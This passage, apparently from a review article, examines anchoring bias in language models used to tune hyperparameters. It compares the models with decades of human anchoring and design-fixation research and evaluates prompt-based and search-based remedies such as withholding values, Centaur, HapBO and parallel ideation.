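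*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* contains more direct but inconclusive evidence that a relevant number may remove nearly all variety from a model's answers. Lou and Sun asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question 30 times, with settings that allowed considerable randomness. When the prompt contained one relevant figure, such as last Tuesday's price for a question about next Tuesday's, the answers had a standard deviation of about zero in 78 of 108 cases. When the figure was irrelevant, the answers varied in all 16 cases. However, the relevant and irrelevant figures accompanied different questions, and no question was asked without a figure, so differences between the questions could explain the contrast.

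A proper measurement would involve asking an open model for a learning rate under three conditions (no recommendation, a recommendation of 0.0003 and a recommendation of 0.003) and computing the probability of each value on a logarithmic grid. If the standard deviation were smaller with both recommendations than with none, a number could narrow a model's proposals before the search had produced any scores. If only the centre of the distribution moved, the narrowing would have to come from the later trials. Researchers can't do this calculation when a model's probabilities aren't available, but they can estimate the spread by asking the same question many times. Repeated sampling would also be practical for reasoning models, whose final answer depends on the chain of thought sampled before it. The internal studies cover only models with up to about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those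 used in most of the searches.

Even a clear result for single answers would leave part of the question open, because each score changes the prompt and so changes the distribution. Over a whole search,

variance of all proposals = average variance at each trial + variance of the centres between trials.

Suppose the proposals at each trial have a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude, and their centre moves with a standard deviation of 0.5 as scores arrive. The standard deviation of the whole search is then √(0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 0.51. An anchor that halved the spread at each trial would barely change this total, but one that only reduced the centre's movement to 0.1 would cut it to 0.14. An anchor could therefore narrow the search mainly by weakening the model's response to scores. None of these experiments gave the model any scores, so they did not test this possibility.

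## How the effect compares with anchoring in people

Psychologists can't compute the probability of every answer a person might give, so they study human anchoring indirectly, by testing which numbers influence people's answers and under what conditions. After fifty years, they still disagree about the cause. Each of their main explanations predicts something about language models, and results in earlier sections bear on most of these predictions.

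### Explanations of human anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen, adjust it towards a better answer and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich later described the adjustment as a loop in which people check whether the current value is plausible and move it until it is. They stop at the first plausible value, which is usually on the anchor's side of the truth. Epley and Gilovich first applied this account to starting points that people supply for themselves, such as 0°C when estimating the freezing point of vodka.

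Suppose someone considers any value from L to U plausible. An anchor above U leads to the answer U, an anchor below L leads to L, and an anchor inside the range needs no adjustment. With one anchor on each side of the range,

anchoring index = (U − L) / (high anchor − low anchor).

The index is 0 for a person who knows the answer, because L = U, and 1 for a person who knows nothing, because both anchors seem plausible. This matches Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B on familiar and invented quantities. Weighing evidence by its precision predicts the same extremes, but the two explanations make different predictions for partial knowledge. If a model adjusts from the anchor, its answer stops changing once the anchor is outside the plausible range, whereas if it gives the anchor a fixed weight, its answer keeps moving as the anchor becomes more extreme.

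Adjustment takes time, so people in a hurry should stop closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this as

adjustment after t seconds = ⌊t / pause⌋ × strength,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the total stops growing after a fixed number of steps. With steps of 50 km and two seconds between steps, a person has moved 100 km after five seconds. In four preregistered studies with 898 people, time limits had no detectable effect on anchoring. One study asked for the lengths of rivers, with anchors at half or twice the true value. The gap between answers after high and low anchors was 1,629 km with a two-minute limit and about 1,500 km without one. People with the limit finished in less than half the time but didn't report feeling more hurried, so the pressure may have been too mild.

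Falk Lieder and colleagues also expect more anchoring when time is short, but they regard it as a rational use of limited time. In a simplified version of their account, the anchor starts at a distance d from the best estimate, each step multiplies the remaining distance by r, and each step costs c. The person wants to minimise

total cost = d × rⁿ + c × n,

where n is the number of steps. The best place to stop leaves an error of c / ln(1/r). If r = 0.8 and c = 2, that error is about 9, and doubling the cost of a step doubles it to about 18. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on anchors when time was costly, although Röseler and colleagues doubt that their unusual task measured ordinary anchoring.

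Under both accounts, language models should be less anchored when they reason more. The reasoning models in SynAnchors and in the price negotiations were less anchored, but they differ from the other models in many ways besides the length of their reasoning. Jhang's results fit less well, because asking for five estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index but raised that of gpt-oss-120b.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) attribute anchoring to memory. Under their account, called selective accessibility, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with the anchor, which then influence the estimate. Someone deciding whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords might think of its long, jagged coastline, and still have that in mind when estimating the number. In their experiments, the anchor had more influence when the facts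 it brought to mind applied to the estimate. When the comparison and the estimate concerned sufficiently different things, the effect could reverse.

Selective accessibility predicts little anchoring on invented quantities, because there are no facts to recall. Bose found almost complete anchoring on them, so it can't be the main cause in the model Bose tested. It has also lost support as an explanation of human anchoring. Röseler and colleagues consider that later experiments have falsified it, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found results that fitted adjustment better. Researchers could test selective accessibility more directly in a reasoning model than in a person, by counting how many of the facts in the model's written reasoning support a high answer and checking whether the count rises with the anchor.

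Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's 2012 scale distortion theory holds that anchors change people's answers rather than their beliefs. Someone who has just estimated a wolf's weight in pounds gives a lower figure for a giraffe, because a thousand pounds now sounds like a lot. According to the theory, the person's idea of a giraffe hasn't changed, so judgments on a different scale shouldn't change either. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, however, people's estimates followed the anchor for the object in question even after twelve intervening questions on the same scale, and the most recent number had little effect.

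If the theory is right, a recommended learning rate of 0.0003 should have less influence on a model that answers in another form, such as choosing between two training curves. No study described here tests this. Jhang's finding that answer format changes the index is only loosely consistent with the prediction, since the answers stayed on the same scale. Whether an anchor distorts the model's belief or only its answer matters less in a search than in psychology, because the software runs whatever number the model prints.

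Finally, people may treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably considers 2,500 a sensible figure. This explanation, known as conversational inference, predicts that anchoring will disappear when the number is obviously random. The newest models in Jhang's study fit that prediction, since numbers labelled as random had no statistically significant effect on them. Qwen3-8B and Jev, the decision model whose sentences changed with a roll of dice, don't fit it, so one explanation may not cover all language models.

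### How large and reliable the human effect is

In the meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors. On average, the mean answers of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 0.825 times the standard deviation of individual answers. The effect remained large after they corrected for publication bias.

This kind of effect size is a poor basis for comparing people with models. It is approximately

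effect size = anchoring index × (high anchor − low anchor) / standard deviation of answers.

In the wheel experiment, answers moved by 20 points. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 24, the effect size would be 0.83. A model with an index of only 0.05 would move by 2.75 points, but if its answers had a standard deviation of 1, its effect size would be 2.75. The model would appear more than three times as anchored as people because its answers vary so little. The index avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much answers vary.

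Anchoring replicates very well in its standard form. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with 36 groups of participants, and every question produced a significant effect in every group. The effect sizes ranged from 1.17 for the distance between San Francisco and New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States, compared with an average of 0.93 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's original study. But the replication presented the anchors as true bounds, telling people for example that the distance was more than 1,500 miles, so it was sensible for them to move their estimates somewhat towards the anchors.

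Other forms of anchoring are much less reliable. In experiments on incidental anchors, people saw an irrelevant number, such as the 97 in the name of the restaurant Studio 97, and then estimated what they would spend there. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) concludes that these effects don't hold up. David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2020 meta-analysis with new experiments. Schley and Weingarten also found weaker effects or none for incidental anchors, random numbers and anchors in different units from the answer.

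In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with the highest digits then offered about three times as much for a cordless keyboard as those with the lowest. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept in *Anchoring in Economics*, and described the later evidence as weaker and less consistent.

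Language models show part of the same pattern as people. In SynAnchors, stray numbers affected the more capable models less than comparisons did. A recommended learning rate resembles a comparison, the type of anchor whose effect replicates well in people.

A large average effect doesn't mean that some individuals are consistently prone to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed 41 studies that asked each person several anchoring questions. A person's susceptibility on one question said little about their susceptibility on the next, with an average correlation of 0.126. The standard formula for the reliability of a test with k questions and an average correlation of r is

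reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The typical study used six questions, which gives a reliability of 0.46. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take about 28 questions. The same analysis cites evidence that broad personality traits have no average relationship with anchoring. Takenami and colleagues also found no significant relationship when they assigned personalities to models, but two null results are weak evidence that people and models are similar.

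Anchoring in models also varies between tasks. GPT-4o's index was 0.34 on one task and 0.13 on another. An experimenter can ask a model hundreds of questions without fatigue affecting the answers, which makes the reliability problem easier to solve.

### Estate agents and judges

Experts might be expected to ignore a bad number because they have better information. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested this with estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. The agents toured a house and read a packet of information about it, including a list price that the researchers had altered. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. Their anchoring index was therefore

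(75,190 − 67,811) / (83,900 − 65,900) ≈ 0.41.

Business students who did the same task had an index of 0.48, so expertise made little difference. The agents generally denied that the list price had influenced them. A list price carries information because sellers set it with the market in mind, so the agents may have been right to give it some weight.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ruled out that excuse in 2006 by using a dice roll as the anchor, which nobody could defend treating as evidence. They gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9, an index of 0.42.

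Later research supports an anchoring effect in legal settings but suggests that a single experiment may overstate it. A meta-analysis of legal studies, summarised by Palo Alto University, found an average effect size of 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without. The effect may be larger without a control group because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, so they measure the upward and downward pulls together. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of publication bias.

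The dice experiment is one of the few that researchers have adapted for a language model. Jev's average sentence also changed with the dice total, in the same direction as in people. But Jev's expertise differs from a judge's. A judge has handled many real cases and remembers some of them, while a model has read about sentencing but never seen how its own sentences turned out. Similarly, a model may have read thousands of training scripts without ever having tuned a network's learning rate itself, so neither "expert" nor "novice" describes it well.

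### Design fixation

The estate agents and judges each gave one answer, whereas engineers asked for several designs do something closer to a search. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students and professional engineers problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also saw a drawing of an example design with known flaws. They produced about as many designs as the other participants, but their designs shared more of the example's features, including its flaws. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both, and participants who saw it used them more often than those who didn't.

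Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. It is closer to narrowing in an LLM optimiser than anchoring in estimation is, because it concerns the range of things a person proposes. Two designers might each produce ten cups, one using five ways of preventing spills and the other using two. This difference might not show if each gave only their best design, just as narrowing may not show in an anchoring index if the median stays the same.

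The example also resembles a seed configuration more than a wheel of fortune does. It is a complete solution to the problem, supplied by someone who presumably thought it would help. Copying from it is often sensible, but copying the unnecessary parts does harm. A model that starts from a default forest of 100 trees and varies only the depth may be doing something similar.

Studies of design fixation also help separate the effect of a supplied value from that of a prior. Designers who see no example still draw on familiar solutions, so their designs show how much of an example's content would have appeared without it. Jansson and Smith included this control group, but Rodrigues and colleagues started every run from the same default and had no such comparison.

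Later studies suggest that fixation is not uniformly harmful. Purcell and Gero (1996) found that mechanical engineers were more prone to it than industrial designers, who seemed more concerned with being different. In a 2010 study by Julie Linsey and colleagues, engineering design professors also fixated on an example and were only partly aware of doing so. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples explored fewer categories of solution, but that their ideas were more novel on average. The examples seem to have encouraged people to search a few categories in more depth. Good LLM optimisers in the study by Zhang and colleagues also concentrated on a promising region, although, unlike the designers, they were responding to scores.

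Vigraham's teams of models provide the nearest equivalent. Finished code from an earlier team usually narrowed their discussion, as an example design might narrow an engineer's ideas. But Vigraham counted the trade-offs teams discussed, while Jansson and Smith examined the designs people drew, so we can't tell from these results whether people or models fixate more.

The parallel is also limited because a drawing contains dozens of features, whereas a recommended learning rate is one number. Designers in these experiments received no score after each sketch, so they had less evidence than an optimiser for deciding whether to keep or abandon the example.

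### Comparing people and models

| | People | Language models | Nearest matched evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the anchoring index | Usually 0.3 to 0.6 | From below 0 to above 1 | Questions about United Nations membership |
| Knowing the answer | Tends to reduce anchoring | Reduced the median index to 0 in gpt-oss-120B | None that varies knowledge by degrees |
| Absurd anchors | Still shift answers | Mostly followed on invented quantities, occasionally rejected | None |
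| Expertise | Agents 0.41, students 0.48 | No clear equivalent | Dice and sentencing, in one model |
| Warnings | Some reduce anchoring | Little or no benefit in the few models tested | None |
| Scores after each answer | No matched experiment | Many searches, but seldom with a varied anchor | None |

The United Nations questions allow the closest comparison of effect size between people and models. The median shift across Valencia-Clavijo's six small models amounts to an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in the wheel experiment. But the models answered about different groups of countries, and Valencia-Clavijo used the average of all possible answers instead of a median of actual ones. The models are also far weaker than current ones. These results can't fairly rank people against models, and Vaccaro's 2,430 versions suggest that a different wording could reverse the order.

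Knowledge appears to work differently in people. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, people who felt they knew more about a subject were less anchored. But *What have I just done?* found that anchors shifted people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose takes the human index to be about 0.49 and notes that gpt-oss-120B lacked this middle range of partial reliance. That conclusion is premature, because the experiment had no questions that the model partly knew.

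People also respond to anchors that can't possibly be right. Orr and Guthrie begin *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* by asking whether the average temperature in San Francisco is above or below 558 degrees, and warn readers that the question would probably affect their estimate. Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or of 140. The average estimates of his age at death were 50 and 67. That 17-year shift is large, but the anchors were 131 years apart, so the index is only 17 / 131 ≈ 0.13. This is how more extreme anchors can increase the effect size, as they did in the metastudy, while the index falls.

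On invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B adopted most anchors almost fully but completely rejected a few implausible ones. In a search, a model like this might ignore an absurd default, such as a learning rate of 50, but fully adopt one that is wrong but believable.

Warnings are harder to compare because researchers have warned people and models in different ways. Debiasing interventions reduced anchoring in the metastudy, but Jansson and Smith's explicit ban on straws didn't stop designers from using them. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt didn't help gpt-oss-120B. But naming the experiment doesn't tell the model to disregard the number, and a person told only that they were in an anchoring study might not resist the anchor either.

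Such comparisons can be unstable even when all the participants are people. An earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's *50 Years of Anchoring* found smaller effects in studies that paid people for accuracy, but found no such difference in its own experiment, which varied payment directly. The studies that paid people may have differed from the others in ways besides payment.

The largest gap is that no study described here gives people and models the same search problem, varies a recommended value and gives them a score after each attempt. The physical problems used by Redko and colleagues would also suit people. A participant could set two sliders for the hidden constants, see the loss and try again fifty times, with or without a recommended starting point. The same coverage formula would apply to the participant's choices and the model's.

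### Similar answers and different causes

Even a close match between people and models in such an experiment wouldn't show that they anchor for the same reason. A model's training data contains the published results of the classic experiments and a lot of text by people who were themselves anchored, such as buyers who discuss a house in terms of its list price. A model could reproduce the pattern in either source without adjusting from a starting point or recalling facts that fit the anchor.

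Malberg and colleagues consider human-written training data and later training on human preferences likely sources of bias in language models. They tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. Imitation could explain so many similarities to people, but so could limitations that people and models share.

Bose's experiments on conformity show that a model's resemblance to people can be misleading. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. Gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model gave the wrong answer 83.3% of the time, sometimes after writing down the correct one. Llama 3.3 70B, when told the experiment's name and that it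 was an agreeable character, conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with unfamiliar material. The textbook trials alone would have looked like a successful replication of a human bias.

Anchoring didn't follow this pattern, since it didn't depend on naming the experiment and was strongest on unfamiliar material. Gpt-oss-120B therefore doesn't seem to have been imitating a famous study. It may still have learned from ordinary text that an answer tends to resemble the numbers before it, which would be a different cause from those proposed in the psychological theories.

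The best way to prevent anchoring depends on its cause. If a model stops adjusting too early, a longer chain of thought should help. If it treats every number as a hint, the prompt should include the number's source. If it has learned that nearby numbers tend to be alike, neither change is sure to work, and removing the number may be more effective than explaining it.

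## Whether prompts or search procedures can undo the narrowing

The three views imply different remedies. If a supplied number biases the model, removing or rewording it should widen the search. If the model is using the number as evidence, it should rely on the number less when the prompt gives a reason to doubt it. If the narrowness comes from the model's own tendencies, rewording should do little, and only a different search procedure will help.

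Rewording the prompt is a better test of what narrowed the search than changing the search procedure, because software that sends some trials to distant regions will widen any search, whatever made it narrow.

### Telling the model to ignore the number

Lou and Sun tested four changes to the prompt in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, using 12 questions about events such as the Sunday afternoon temperature in Ottawa. Each prompt contained a relevant fact (for Ottawa, the previous Sunday's temperature of 68°F) and a forecasting game player's prediction, either low (60°F) or high (76°F). The researchers asked the models to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on their answer and correct it.

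The table gives an approximate anchoring index, calculated from the published differences between answers after the two predictions and averaged over the 12 questions.

| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stated principles | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Instruction to ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

No remedy lowered the index noticeably. The third is the most informative because a forecast is real evidence, so a model could reasonably follow it until told not to, but following it after that is hard to defend as good use of information. However, the instruction also described the forecast as coming from an expert, which may have given it more authority.

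Lou and Sun partly offset anchoring in GPT-4 by putting both the low and the high prediction in the prompt. On 8 of the 12 questions, GPT-4's answer was then close to the one it gave with neither prediction. On the Ottawa question, its average answer was about 61°F with the low prediction and 76°F with the high one (both with step-by-step reasoning), and 68.5°F when the prompt included both.

In all eight cases, the two predictions were on either side of the original answer. The other four questions suggest that GPT-4 was just picking a number between them. On one, it answered 6 without a prediction, 9.0 and 11.7 with one prediction, and 10 with both. Opposed anchors therefore cancel only if the right answer is near the middle, and choosing such a pair requires knowing roughly what the answer is. GPT-4's original answer for Ottawa was also exactly 68°F, the previous Sunday's temperature,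 so giving it both predictions may have returned it to a different anchor.

An engineer could similarly recommend both 0.0001 and 0.01 as learning rates. If the model always settled between them, its proposals would cluster around 0.001 and the search would be no wider.

### Asking the model to reason

Huang and colleagues tested a longer list of remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

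| Remedy | Llama, comparisons | Llama, stray numbers | Qwen, comparisons | Qwen, stray numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 29 | 43 | 35 |
| Request to think carefully | 38 | 34 | 47 | 38 |
| A relevant background fact | 43 | 62 | 38 | 43 |
| A second attempt at the answer | 37 | 41 | 55 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | 38 | 25 | 43 | 28 |
| The model's own criteria | 19 | 33 | 35 | 50 |

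The last remedy adds a step after the usual conversation. The model gets up to 128 tokens to set out its own criteria for judging the quantity without a reference value, and is then asked for a more accurate answer. On comparison questions, which most resemble a recommended learning rate, this halved the share of anchored questions for Llama and lowered it for Qwen. The extra turn alone can't explain the improvement, because a plain second attempt hardly helped Llama and made Qwen worse.

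However, the same remedy made both models worse on stray numbers. The fine-tuning figures understate any benefit because Huang and colleagues kept the original results for the questions they had trained on. They also tried two versions of a decoding method that contrasts a model's early and late layers, but these lowered the share of anchored comparisons by at most three percentage points.

Models trained to reason were less anchored to begin with, but they were still anchored to some degree. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor didn't affect its answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that other considerations may have weakened the anchor's influence, but the model may instead have mentioned the anchor less because it could already estimate the answer well.

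Random numbers had no significant effect on some newer models in Jhang's experiment, so those models may not need a remedy for them. That finding may not extend to an engineer's recommendation, which isn't random.

Longer reasoning uses extra tokens, but this is minor when each trial requires training a network. More importantly, reasoning that reduces anchoring could also make a model discount good recommendations. Huang and colleagues measured only how far answers moved, so their results can't show whether this happened.

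### Withholding the number

Leaving a value out is more reliable than asking a model to disregard it. In the blind mode of Jain and Linares's framework, the prompt omits the target and baseline and lists only the configuration and main score of each earlier run. It gives the permitted range of each hyperparameter, but not which values tend to work.

In blind mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a long way from its starting point on a task that involved training a network to steer a spacecraft to a target. Over 57 experiments, the average miss fell from about 16 metres to 0.094 metres, and the model tried network widths up to about 900 units in a permitted range of 16 to 1,024. The best of 60 random configurations missed by 0.635 metres, although the random search sampled from a smaller range of training lengths.

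Jain and Linares never ran the search with the hidden information restored, so their results can't show whether hiding it helped. They also ran only one search per problem. Blind mode removed some anchors but left the seed, the first configuration, in the history with its score.

Withholding also takes away useful information. In the docking problem, the spacecraft had to stay out of a forbidden zone, and the main score was

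score = average miss in metres + 10 × share of time inside the zone.

A score of 1.5 could mean a miss of 1.5 metres with no violations, or a miss of 0.5 metres with 10% of the time spent inside the zone. The two cases call for different corrections, but a history containing only the main score doesn't show which one occurred.

Two of the framework's other rules address narrow search more directly. The software rejects any configuration the model has already tried, which rules out the repeated measurements that used up most of some models' budgets in Karim and Keon's experiment. It also doesn't let the model stop before reaching the target unless the model has completed at least six experiments and varied at least four kinds of setting. Banning repeats is a drawback when scores are noisy. The best docking run scored 0.33, but when each finalist was run ten more times with new random seeds,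 that run's configuration averaged 0.61 and another averaged 0.38.

A prompt can also recommend a range instead of a single value, which withholds less than removing the recommendation entirely. The ranges in blind mode are only limits on what the software accepts. None of the experiments described here compares a recommended range with a recommended value. A range of 0.0001 to 0.001 would give the model less guidance about where to start than a value of 0.0003, so the first few trials would probably be worse.

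Another option is to ask for the model's own proposals before showing it any value. Huang and colleagues similarly asked for independent criteria, but only after the model had seen the anchor. In a search, the software could ask for five learning rates, run them, and only then reveal the recommended one. This would use half of a ten-trial budget, and the recommended value might beat all five. It would at least show how widely the model searches unaided. Vigraham suggested checking this before supplying guidance, though the evidence for that rule is weak.

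### Abstract and direct hints

Guidance can also leave out the answer while keeping something useful. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, compared hints of this kind while training three small models on mathematics and science problems. In their form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. Each attempt gets a weight of

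(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts then get a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the correct reasoning more likely. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from them.

When every attempt at a problem failed, the researchers added a hint and let the model try again. The hint was one of four kinds:

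- an abstract cue naming the knowledge the problem requires
- the first quarter of a worked solution
- an explanation of why the answer is correct
- the answer itself, with a warning not to accept it blindly.

Abstract cues worked best as training hints, and performance got worse as hints revealed more of the answer. After training with cues the models had written themselves, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 37.5% accuracy on six benchmarks and Qwen3-4B averaged 80.1%, compared with 35.9% and 79.3% after the same training without hints. The models took the benchmarks without hints. Training with hints also increased the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, while ordinary training left that share unchanged. This somewhat resembles widening a search, because the model reached solutions it had never found before.

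Direct hints may do harm because a model given the answer learns to justify it instead of finding it. But this explanation concerns what the model learns for later problems, while an engineer wants a good configuration in the current search. The model in this study also needed the correct answer to write abstract hints, and nobody has that answer for a new search. Evidence from searches is mixed. A vague warning had the best average result in Ran and colleagues' kernel experiment, but only the specific description helped in the battery study by Han and colleagues.

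### Giving most trials to classical search

The design of Centaur, the combination of CMA-ES and a language model that Redko and colleagues tested, comes from *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Centaur keeps many numbers in the prompt but lets CMA-ES choose most of the configurations. CMA-ES draws each suggestion from a bell-shaped distribution with a centre μ, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which records which hyperparameters should change together. On about 30% of trials, the prompt gives the language model this suggestion, μ, σ, C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and the model can override the suggestion. CMA-ES updates μ, σ and C from every result, including results from the model's own choices.

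The models nearly always used the option to override. Qwen3.5-27B did so every time, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B did so 95% of the time. In one successful override, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that needs less memory. CMA-ES has no built-in information about either advantage and would have to infer both from the scores.

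The researchers varied the share of trials given to the model. The table shows the final loss, where lower is better. The default configuration's loss is about 0.991.

| Who chose the configurations | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES only | 0.9785 | 0.9785 |
| Model on 10% of trials | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| Model on 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| Model on 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| Model on 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
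| Model on 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |
| Model only, without CMA-ES | 0.9908 | 0.9904 |

The 27B version did almost as badly as the plain LLM optimiser when the model chose 80% of the configurations. CMA-ES learns from every trial, so a run of similar proposals from the model may have given it little information about the rest of the search space.

Centaur's advantage over classical search is less certain. TPE's 0.9768 is practically the same as Centaur's result with either Qwen model. Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9739, about 2.2 standard errors better than TPE. The 30% setting and the two extremes each had three runs, and the other settings had two. The benchmark had only one task, and its 24-hour limit did not count the time the language models took to respond.

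Centaur did search more widely than the plain LLM optimiser. With each hyperparameter's range scaled to length 1, the average standard deviation of its proposals was 0.115 with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.035 for that model alone and 0.158 for CMA-ES alone. But this doesn't mean the model itself became more adventurous. If 70% of the trials had the spread of CMA-ES and 30% had the model's own narrow spread around the same centre, the total would be

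√(0.7 × 0.158² + 0.3 × 0.035²) ≈ 0.13.

The actual figure is slightly lower, so CMA-ES could account for all of the extra width. Redko and colleagues found a similar result on their physical problems, where Centaur covered 70% of the space and the LLM alone covered about 22%. Both results are consistent with models searching narrowly by default, but they would also occur if the numbers in the prompt caused the narrowing.

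Centaur's main drawback is that the model gets fewer turns. This could hurt results in a short run if the model's prior knowledge is more informative than the scores, and CMA-ES needs a fair number of trials to learn a useful covariance matrix. The tested runs each had more than 300 trials, so they can't show how Centaur would perform with ten.

### Turning advice into a prior

With a short budget, it makes more sense to use advice from the start and let the results correct it. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, do this by consulting a language model once, before the search begins. Their system, HapBO, works as follows:

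1. The model reads a description of the problem, which can include an expert's advice in ordinary language.
2. It writes the advice in a fixed vocabulary of shapes, such as a peak at a certain value or a region to avoid, and states how confident it is.
3. A program converts this into a belief π(x), between 0 and 1, for every configuration x. It also calculates a trust level α, between 0.1 and 0.9, from the stated confidence and the source of each belief.
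4. Bayesian optimisation runs as usual, except that it multiplies the value of trying each configuration by M(x) = 1 − α + απ(x).

In one task, tuning XGBoost, the model estimated that the best learning rate was near 0.021, with a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.1, and that the best tree depth was near 8. Its reported confidence was high (0.70). The program multiplies that confidence by 0.65, the weight it gives to beliefs from a model's general knowledge, so α = 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46. The multiplier then ranges from 1 for a configuration that fully matches the advice to about 0.54 for one that completely contradicts it.

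The usual value of a trial is its expected improvement, the average amount by which it should beat the best result so far, counting failures to improve as zero. Suppose this is 0.004 near the recommended learning rate. A distant configuration will be tried first if its own expected improvement exceeds 0.004 / 0.54 ≈ 0.0074. As trials near the recommendation leave less to gain there, that threshold falls and the search moves away. The advice can delay a distant trial but can't rule it out, because the multiplier is always at least 0.1.

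This nearly satisfies the evidence view, since the weight on advice depends on its source. But α reflects claimed reliability, not measured accuracy. An expert who is very confident but wrong gets an α of 0.9, and a distant configuration then needs ten times the expected improvement to be chosen.

On 40 hyperparameter problems, HapBO's final configurations had an average validation error 0.0026 above the best possible, compared with 0.0092 for the same Bayesian optimisation without advice. About two thirds of that gain came from random forests. For XGBoost and logistic regression, the advice made almost no difference to the final result.

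Giroux and colleagues also tested bad advice by placing the peak at the worst configuration for each problem. HapBO started badly, then recovered most of the way to random search, faster than all but one of the competing methods that use a language model. The researchers acknowledge that misleading advice can still leave HapBO behind ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the budget is small. In a brain-stimulation task, one sentence of good advice from an expert let the search match ordinary Bayesian optimisation's final result in less than half the trials, while the language model's knowledge alone didn't help.

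HapBO requires little computation. It used about 15,000 tokens once per problem, whereas LLAMBO, which consults the model throughout the search, used about 80,000 for every trial. However, HapBO doesn't let the model revise its advice when surprising scores arrive. The study shows that a search can recover from bad advice, but it didn't measure coverage, so it doesn't show how much the advice narrowed the search.

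### Separate directions in parallel

The remaining approach keeps the model's ideas from influencing each other. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked three models for 150 ideas on each of 12 creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or finding a new use for a shoe. In their main method, the model first names five broad directions in one planning call. The software then requests 30 ideas in each direction, all in parallel, so no request contains an earlier idea.

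They compared this with methods that show the model some first-round ideas and ask for something different. They also tested an instruction to stand out from other likely responses, both alone and combined with each method. They measured diversity by converting each idea to a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaging 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs. The table shows the increase in diversity over a plain request for a novel and appropriate idea.

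| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tokens used, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.1 times |
| Five directions, with the instruction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| Earlier ideas shown, with the instruction (best version) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |

Using the instruction, alone or with the five directions, didn't lower automatic measures of quality. Seven or eight ideas from the combined method were typically spread as evenly across different kinds as all 150 ideas from the plain request.

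The instruction to stand out helped on its own, which is evidence against the strict claim that wording can't change a model's habits. But in the biochemical study, asking models to consider reducing uncertainty barely changed their choices. The instruction to stand out is more specific because it names what to avoid, and the models given it had no scores to draw them back towards a good result.

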